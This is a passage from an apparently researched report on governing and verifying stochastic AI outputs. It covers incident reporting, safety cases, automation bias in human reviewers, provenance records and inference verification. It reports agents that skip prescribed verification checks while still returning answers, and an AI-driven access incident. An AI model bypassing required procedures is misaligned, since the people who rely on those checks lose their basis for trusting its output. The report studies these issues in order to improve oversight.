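The dates also show that a reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to notify the agency within three days of recording the incident, the email would have arrived about 26 days earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. A deadline would not have shortened the nine days after the email either. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the warning then moved slowly through the government.

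The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures, designed and tested for malicious attacks, did not suit a novel incident like this one. In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

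Incident reports can also help organisations that the incident didn't affect. The Princeton University researchers recommend a scheme like aviation's, in which people file anonymous, structured reports that the whole industry can learn from. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report. The review recommends that Australia consider making such reports mandatory, with a time limit.

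### When the procedure matters even if the answer is right

An agent can also skip the prescribed work and still give the right answer. Schabert and Peters (2026) tested this in *One Step at a Time* on 13 business tasks with written procedures. In one task, the agent had to verify a business customer by running a series of checks with particular tools. Four open-weight models worked on the same 90 cases under two conditions. The model either received the whole procedure in its prompt or got one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the model had reported a result.

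| Model | Right answers with the whole procedure | Of these, with at least half the checks | Right answers with one step at a time | Of these, with at least half the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 28 | 39 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 37 | 54 | 54 |

When the models had the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of their correct answers came from runs that bypassed it. Schabert and Peters describe these answers as produced without any of the prescribed checks. However, they counted a run as bypassing the procedure if it called fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these runs may have included a check or two.

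Releasing one step at a time reduced the share to between 0% and 8%, but the models also got fewer answers right, and DeepSeek's total fell by more than half. The number of right answers backed by the checks rose for three models and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

Whether the skipped checks matter depends on what else supports the answer. Nobody needs to know how Claude found its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because several independent programs have checked the proof itself. An answer of "approve" contains no such evidence about the customer. Without the answer key that showed Schabert and Peters that many of the unsupported answers were right, a bank assessing a new customer has the checks as its main reason to believe the answer.

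Accuracy is an especially poor guide when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are on a sanctions list. An agent that approves everyone is right 99% of the time. Another agent searches the list, catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 20 honest applicants. It is right 97.9% of the time, but it is the only one useful for screening.

Other people may also rely on the procedure being followed. US law treats a medicine as adulterated if its manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can find anything wrong with it. A customer refused an account can reasonably ask for the same checks as everyone else.

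A procedure can be wrong, however. Schabert and Peters excluded a task on warehouse deliveries because its barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek followed the procedure, it got 45% of the answers right. With more freedom, it ignored the tool, read the result from its input data and got 57% right. The step-by-step record helped to reveal the broken tool, which a higher score would have hidden, but until someone repaired it, an agent following the procedure would have made more mistakes.

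Releasing steps one at a time is itself a technical control, and it can take over the job of stopping an agent from skipping ahead. But across 12 of the tasks, it lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points and made each run cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Accuracy fell most in tasks where the right path depended on decisions along the way. The control also works less well than the main figures suggest. If a run had to include every expected tool to count as following the procedure, GLM and Kimi followed it slightly less often with the control than without. The measure also ignores the order of the tools and whether the agent used their results.

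Someone or something still has to decide what steps the procedure contains. In one customer-service task, the steps led agents to consider escalating a complaint before considering whether it was resolved. The records showed where the runs went wrong, and a second AI agent put the steps in a better order within a minute. This reduced the loss of accuracy in pilot runs from 14 points to 4. So AI can help repair a procedure, at least when somebody has an answer key that shows which results were wrong.

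### Management systems and safety cases

An organisation can do all these things and still leave gaps between them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system that connects them. Leaders set a policy and assign roles. Staff assess the risks and the likely effects on people, set objectives, control how they develop and run their systems, measure the results, correct problems, and repeat the cycle. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and the life of a system, and the organisation has to justify which ones it applies. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

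A safety case instead starts with a claim about the system, such as that it is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim down into smaller ones until evidence can support each one, and it states the assumptions made. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

The management system makes sure that someone grades outputs, reviews changes and investigates incidents, and the safety case shows why the results justify using this particular system. An organisation could have a certified management system without ever writing a safety case.

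### Does following a process prevent failures?

Critics mainly object that certificates describe activities. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, and organisations choose their own objectives, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model makes ten times as many mistakes as the other's. Tuan and Sanyal find the same gap in most AI governance frameworks, which specify what organisations should verify but not how.

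When the safety engineer John McDermid published *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* in 2001, standards for critical software mostly prescribed how to develop it, on the assumption that a good process produces sufficiently safe software. McDermid found little evidence for that assumption and wanted developers to present evidence about the software itself.

The evidence is still limited, partly because nobody can build many aircraft with and without a prescribed process and compare them. One partial test came from a British review of software in the C-130J transport aircraft. Andy German reported in 2003 that the reviewers had found no discernible difference in error rates between programs developed to Level A and Level B. This is weaker evidence against process than it sounds, because the guidance then in use required Level B programs to meet 65 of Level A's 66 objectives, though with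 less independence for some of them. The comparison therefore tests only the small difference in rigour between the two levels, not the effect of having such a process at all.

The safety record of airliners is the best argument that the software process improves safety. Investigators have rarely traced a fatal crash to a program that departed from its requirements. But aviation also has trained pilots, duplicated equipment and thorough accident investigation, so it's hard to say how much the software process contributes.

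The process has also missed errors in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control program did broadly what its designers had specified, but it acted on faulty readings from a single sensor. Although the industry has practised change control for decades, it failed here because Boeing gave the program more power over the tail during development without fully reassessing the danger.

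Paperwork can even make matters worse, because people may stop thinking about a danger once a document covers it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, called its preparation "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the work as form-filling.

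Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the risks, and have the people who operate the aircraft write and use them. But his findings weaken the argument that safety cases are the solution to empty process, because the Nimrod's safety case was itself an empty process.

### Tying process to measured results

A better safety case would contain results that could prove it wrong. Suppose a manufacturer claims that at most 1% of the Satisfied labels in its glucose meter drafts are wrong. Experts grade 500 of them and find no errors, which gives an upper limit of 0.6%. That number supports the claim only if several other things are true, and most of them depend on the process:

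| What has to be true | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The experts recognise a wrong label | Two of them grade each draft separately, and the manufacturer measures how often they agree |
| The developers did not fit the system to these drafts | A separate group chose the drafts and kept them from the developers |
| Future drafts resemble the graded ones | The intended use covers only glucose meters, and the group drew its sample at random from real work |
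| The system in use is the one that the experts graded | Staff review every change and repeat the grading when necessary |
| Somebody will notice if the claim stops being true | Experts grade a new sample every month, and a named person can stop the system |

Here a reader can examine the purpose of each process step. For example, the limit of 0.6% would mean much less if the developers had seen the drafts. The measurements also test the process, because a monthly sample with 20 wrong labels would refute the claim even if the paperwork were complete.

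The Nimrod aircraft illustrates why technical controls and organisational process are both necessary. Its thirty years of flying were a measured result, and they persuaded people that it was safe. But the Royal Air Force had added air-to-air refuelling partway through those years, so the early record did not apply to the aircraft that caught fire. Under a good process, someone would have connected the change with the record and asked what evidence of safety remained.

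Some proposals already tie approval to test results. Tuan and Sanyal would issue a certificate for one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected, based on tests that a program derives from the applicable rules. This is much more specific than a certificate for a whole organisation. In their pilot, however, the generated tests covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on their list. An approval based on those tests would leave the rest unchecked, and a reader who saw only the verdict would not know which requirements had been tested.

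The approach also doesn't remove the bias that Haddon-Cave found. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, an objection Leveson has raised to safety cases in general. It helps to have someone else, with access to the raw results, look for reasons the claim might be false. But formal independence is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised.

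Experts can check a process against measured results when errors are common enough to count. They can't grade enough drafts to verify a claim of one dangerous approval in a million, so the argument for that claim depends on proofs, limits on what the system can do, and confidence in the process itself, for which the evidence is weakest.

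## Do human reviewers catch the errors that remain?

Human review is the process step people most often propose for stochastic outputs. A reviewer is another checker, catching some wrong outputs and rejecting some good ones. In experiments, reviewers did fairly well when errors were common, but missed a much larger share of them when errors were rare or when a machine had already suggested the wrong answer.

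### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when better evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students ran a simple flight simulation. They steered with a joystick, watched a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

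| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make them check it.

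The aid still improved the total score, because it was usually right. At the rates in the table, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

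### The prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the founding experiment, which used simulated baggage screening, in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. This happens partly because people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and partly because they get used to pressing the "nothing there" button.

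The effect continues at much lower rates. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professionals search for targets this rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

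A good checker therefore makes the reviewer's job harder. In the earlier example, a checker accepted 9,330 drafts, of which 20 were wrong. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each draft would reach a wrong one about once every 78 hours. These experiments all involved searching images, though. The effect may be weaker for reading a draft against its source, which is slower and more deliberate.

### Trials with doctors

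Review works well when errors are frequent and visible. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

Wrong suggestions that look plausible are much more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

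| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers made mistakes more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

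Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

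Both averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the first group got only about 62% right on the three with planted errors. Some of those physicians may never have consulted the wrong recommendation, so the share who read it and rejected it could be even lower.

Warning reviewers about specific cases seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage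 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Here, a technical control made a process step work better, but the trial can't separate the light's effect from the benchmark score's. If the three models shared an error with ChatGPT, the light could show green for a wrong recommendation and make a physician more likely to accept it.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who did and didn't have a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's wrong assessments the physicians caught.

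### Is a person with a model better than either alone?

A reviewer can improve on a model only by correcting more errors than they introduce. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. Access didn't significantly improve their reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups, and 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

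In that trial, the physicians often failed to benefit from good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Other results are more favourable to pairing physicians with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger gains when physicians are trained to use the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

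A physician using the model is therefore not reliably better than the model alone, at least on written cases. These cases also favor the model, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the physician has to do that, and may notice something that is never entered into the model.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a field test of human review where the reviewer's duty is clear and the check is quick. Lawyers are supposed to confirm that each decision they cite exists, which usually takes a few minutes in a legal database.

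In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods.

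*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, technical progress has reduced a problem that the duty to check had failed to prevent.

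The database can't show how often reviewers fail. Nobody has counted the filings in which someone found an invented citation and removed it, and courts surely overlook some that remain. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. The cases therefore provide little evidence about trained reviewers.

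Still, professionals sometimes skip the check even when they have strong reason to be careful. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes lawyers for a US advocacy group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with court records. A law firm could refuse to file any brief until such a tool has found every citation in those records, which would be more dependable than a reminder to check citations. A lawyer would still need to read the decisions, because the tool wouldn't detect misrepresented case law, which the Avianca brief also contained.

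### How much does a reviewer add to a checker?

Suppose a reviewer reads all 9,330 drafts that the checker accepted and catches 70% of the 20 wrong ones (about 0.2%), like a radiologist with a 30% miss rate. The reviewer catches 14 and leaves six:

$$0.2\% \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.06\%$$

This holds only if the reviewer catches 70% of the errors that the checker missed. A catch rate measured on ordinary errors could be misleading, because the checker has already removed the easy ones. In the example, there were 200 wrong drafts before the checker ran. Suppose that 160 of them had obvious errors and 40 had subtle ones:

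| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts before any check | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer would catch without a checker | 132 | 8 | 140 (70%) |
| Wrong drafts the checker misses | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, drafts the reviewer catches | 0 | 4 | 4 (20%) |
| Wrong drafts left after both | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The reviewer would catch 70% of all errors but only 20% of those that get past the checker. The final error rate would then be about 0.17%, instead of the 0.06% expected if the reviewer also caught 70% of those errors, so reading more than 9,000 drafts would achieve very little.

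The overlap can also help the organisation. For example, an expert on glucose meters may see at once that a correctly quoted passage doesn't support the label. If the checker misses mainly errors of that kind, the reviewer could catch more than 70% of them. The organisation can find out only by measuring the reviewer on wrong drafts that have passed the checker.

The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Of the accepted drafts, 9,310 are right. If the reviewer changes 0.2% of these to a wrong label, the review adds about 19 errors while removing 14. A second expert should therefore check every label that a reviewer wants to change. This would add little work because there would be few such labels.

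### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions that an algorithm helps to make. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, and that people are mostly unable to do this.

Green argues that requiring a person to make the final decision can be worse than having no requirement. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to that person, which makes it easier to adopt algorithms that should never have been used. The requirement also shifts blame to the reviewer from the people who chose the algorithm and set the pace of review. A clerk who has two minutes to approve each decision becomes responsible for errors that nobody could have found in that time.

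Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case.

The later trials support Green's doubts about reviewers, including trained ones. Review did remove most of the serious errors in dictated notes, but the trials suggest that an organisation can't assume a catch rate of 70%, or any other figure, just because its reviewers are qualified. A manufacturer that counts expert review as a safeguard needs to test how well its experts catch errors, much as it tests its software.

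### Testing and helping reviewers

Airports already test their screeners during normal work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. It notifies screeners when they have found a test image. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

Such tests can also make people better at finding real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. They mixed in extra searches with known targets and gave feedback afterward. In an experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common.

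But when students in another experiment looked for two letters and the test searches contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a manufacturer planted only misread numbers, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but no better at noticing a study of the wrong device.

The manufacturer could mix 20 drafts with known errors into every 1,000 that the checker accepts. Reviewers would have 2% more work, and the share of drafts with errors would rise from about 0.2% to 2.2%. A program would have to remove the planted drafts afterwards to keep them out of the quality record. If a reviewer caught 35 of the first 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%.

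Planted errors are not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Slowing people down doesn't seem to work either. Becker and colleagues list several earlier attempts that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of an image the searcher hadn't looked at.

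Another approach is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the model's. In Skitka's experiment, the students without an aid noticed 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, so people can often find what they would overlook if they relied on a machine to flag it. But the reviewer has to do the whole assessment, which removes most of the time saved by having a draft, so this approach makes more sense for a sample of drafts or for those with the most serious consequences. Asking the model to explain its output takes less work but is less dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

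An organisation can also choose which drafts people read. Suppose reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 9,330 accepted drafts. A random 1,000 would contain about two of the 20 wrong ones. If a warning sign, such as disagreement between repeated runs, placed half the wrong drafts among the 1,000 most suspicious, reviewers would have ten to find, and the higher error rate should make each one easier to notice. The organisation would still need to review some of the other drafts at random, because an error repeated in every run causes no disagreement.

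### A variable process that manufacturers already validate

Drug manufacturers have long relied on human inspectors to check vials for particles, cracks and other defects, even though the same inspector may reject a vial one day and pass it the next. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch points out that manufacturers already validate this process with statistical methods. He argues that similar principles can apply to AI systems whose outputs vary.

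In one common method, named after Julius Knapp, several inspectors examine the same set of vials many times. Vials they reject at least 70% of the time count as definite rejects. To replace the inspectors, a machine must reject those vials at least as reliably as they did. A manufacturer could compare device judgments in the same way, by having several experts and the model assess the same documents repeatedly.

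This would answer part of Green's objection, because it measures what reviewers can do instead of assuming it. Draft EU rules for drug manufacturing would similarly have reviewers monitored "like any other manual process" in some cases. But defects in vials come in fairly few known kinds, and a manufacturer can collect examples of most of them. The ways a document can be misread are much harder to list.

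Some errors show up only when reviewers compare multiple documents. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked plausible. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although some problems there should have been. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words like "sterile" that didn't appear in reports from this site, which did packaging. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

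## What do records and provenance prove about an output?

Bhandari's client could discover its tool's mistake only because it had kept the earlier ratings. Provenance is recorded evidence of which system, inputs and steps produced an output. It covers four separate questions, each with its own mechanism:

| Question | Mechanism | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system produce? | Stored outputs in a hash chain | Whether someone left an output out |
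| What produced it? | A manifest of the model, settings and hardware | Whether the manifest is true |
| Why did the organisation accept it? | A run record with check results and approvals | Whether these were the right checks |
| Can the system produce it again? | Regeneration from the stored configuration | Whether the output was right |

### Recording the output and how it came about

A hash chain reveals later changes to stored outputs, because each hash covers both the new record and the previous hash. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

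$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Suppose someone changes the label in the 40th of 100 drafts. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a different hash for that draft and for every later one. A person who controls the whole file could hide the change by replacing those 61 hashes, so an organisation should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

The chain can't reveal an output that nobody entered. This is a particular problem with stochastic outputs, because an employee who wanted "Satisfied" could repeat a request until the model returned that label, then file only that draft. To prevent this, the server should log every answer before anyone sees it.

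A manifest lists the factors other than the inputs that could change an output. Suzuki's configuration includes the model's parameters, the prompt template, the permitted labels, the search settings, the serving software with its scheduling settings, and the type of GPU with its driver. The manifests don't include the pipeline's source code, so they wouldn't reveal an edit to the program that extracts text. Customers of a commercial service can record much less, because they can't see the hardware or serving software. They can still record which service they used as well as the model's name, since the same model's outputs varied differently on different services.

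Mandl and colleagues, who proposed the Deterministic Envelope, define a run record with four parts: the approved starting state, the path the model took, the result of the exit check and the new official state. The record has to explain how the result came from the starting state and why it passed, but it doesn't have to make the run exactly repeatable.

In the IBAN example, suppose a customer's payment fails because the new code rejects lowercase letters. The run record would show that the code met all seven conditions and that none of them covered lowercase letters. Investigators would then know to add a condition rather than look for a skipped check. If a person approves the result, the record also needs that person's name, the time and the exact draft they saw.

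### Storing an output or regenerating it

A stored output can outlast the system that produced it. According to Suzuki, EU rules require manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implantable devices, which is far longer than a hosted model version lasts. If a manufacturer used a hosted model to draft an assessment of an implant and the provider retired the model a year later, then for the remaining 14 years the stored draft would be the only evidence of the model's output.

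A manufacturer can check whether a validated system still behaves as it did when it produced a record by running the stored documents through the recorded configuration again. The stored record alone can't show this. If the new output is identical byte for byte, the system still behaves the same way. If it differs, the hash chain helps to find the reason, because an intact chain suggests that the system changed rather than the record.

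This reasoning works only for a deterministic system. If a model's answers vary within a day, a different answer a year later does not show that someone altered the record or that the provider changed the model.

Even a manufacturer with its own server will eventually be unable to regenerate its records, because GPUs go out of production. Suzuki recommends archiving the model's parameters, the drivers and a complete copy of the software along with the records. When the manufacturer moves to new hardware, it can rerun the old assessments, list those that changed and store the new results as the reference. Experts would then have to recheck the changed labels. It therefore makes sense to store every output and also regenerate a sample while the hardware lasts.

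### Did the claimed model produce the output?

A manifest only records what the operator says it ran, and a company that sells access to a model can save money by running a cheaper model instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers of well-known models and found one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Honest providers also make mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

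Inference verification tests such claims by recomputing part of the work. If the system is deterministic, the auditor can simply run the request again and look for any difference, as *EigenAI* (2026) does to settle disputes. With a nondeterministic system, the auditor also has to work out whether a difference comes from cheating or harmless rounding.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this with a shared seed. Many serving programs draw a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who has the model and the seed can feed the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy, add the same random numbers and see which token should have won at each place. If *v* is the auditor's token, *c* the provider's, *z* a score and *g* a random number, the gap is

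$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

Suppose that *T* is 1, that "Satisfied", "Not" and "Cannot" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that the seed gives −0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 1.4, 1.5 and 0.3, so the auditor expects "Not". If the provider returned "Satisfied", the gap is 0.1. Rounding could explain that, since a different type of GPU typically shifts the difference between the top two scores by about 0.06. If the provider returned "Cannot", the gap is 1.2, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

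With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But more than 95% often still matched when the provider had made a small change to the set-up, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens. The table shows roughly how many tokens it took to detect a change almost every time, with few false alarms.

| Change from the advertised set-up | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs on different GPUs |
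|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

In the last cell, numerical variation between honest runs on different GPUs was large enough to hide the slightly higher temperature. Karvonen and colleagues could detect it when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, or gave more weight to rare large gaps. A test that needs thousands of tokens can verify a batch of answers but not a single short one.

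Providers could instead send a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Checking these fingerprints detected the use of 4-bit parameters from two tokens. A fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, so a provider could write an answer by other means, run it through the right model and send a valid fingerprint.

### When the model is secret

All these checks require the model's parameters, so customers can't use them on closed commercial models. They can still send test requests and look for answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many requests this takes when a provider substitutes another model on only some of them. If the provider does so on a share ε of requests, and each substituted answer gives itself away with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no sign in *m* requests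 is about e<sup>−ε*qm*</sup>. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

If 10% of requests are substituted, the test has a 50% chance of detecting each substitution, and δ is 5%, then *m* is 60. Sixty requests are only enough to expect a sign of substitution. Honest answers also trigger the test about 5% of the time, so an auditor needs more requests before accusing anyone. Whether the test could detect 4-bit parameters depended on the model and the questions.

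Detection rates for cruder substitutions are higher but uneven. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tested cases where a host replaced a Qwen model of 14 or 32 billion parameters with a smaller Qwen model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its method detected 92.5% of substitutions on average, but only 69% for one pair of models. Two alternative methods averaged 65% and 69%.

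A provider could also prove what it ran without revealing the model. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters but keeps them secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026) then has the provider prove, for an audited request, how far its calculations differed from the committed model's. The auditor accepts differences within a permitted range because exact reproduction is infeasible.

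*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only random samples of the calculation, and the provider can't choose which ones. If at least half of the work was wrong, each sample has at least an even chance of exposing it, so the probability that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2<sup>−105</sup>. Even if the provider made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the chance that any of them would go undetected is less than one in a trillion.

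Under the default threshold, however, a provider could take 49% of the tokens in every answer from a cheaper model and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 691 samples instead of 105 for each part of the proof, and about 6.6 times the work. Proving one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time, in a mode with weaker guarantees, although checking a proof takes only about 10 milliseconds. Song has tried parts of the system on larger models, but customers of the leading commercial models can't yet ask for such a proof.

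### Content credentials and watermarks

People who read a text or see an image usually have no access to its logs or manifests. Content credentials and watermarks are meant to keep some information about origin with the content itself.

A content credential is a signed statement attached to a file, usually in a format called C2PA. The software that makes an image can record that the image is AI-generated, and sign this statement together with a hash of the image. If someone alters the statement or the image, the signature check fails. But it's easy to remove the statement, for example by taking a screenshot. A valid signature shows only who made the statement, so readers still have to decide whether they trust the signer.

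A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains one technique, the green list. Before the model draws each token, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens.

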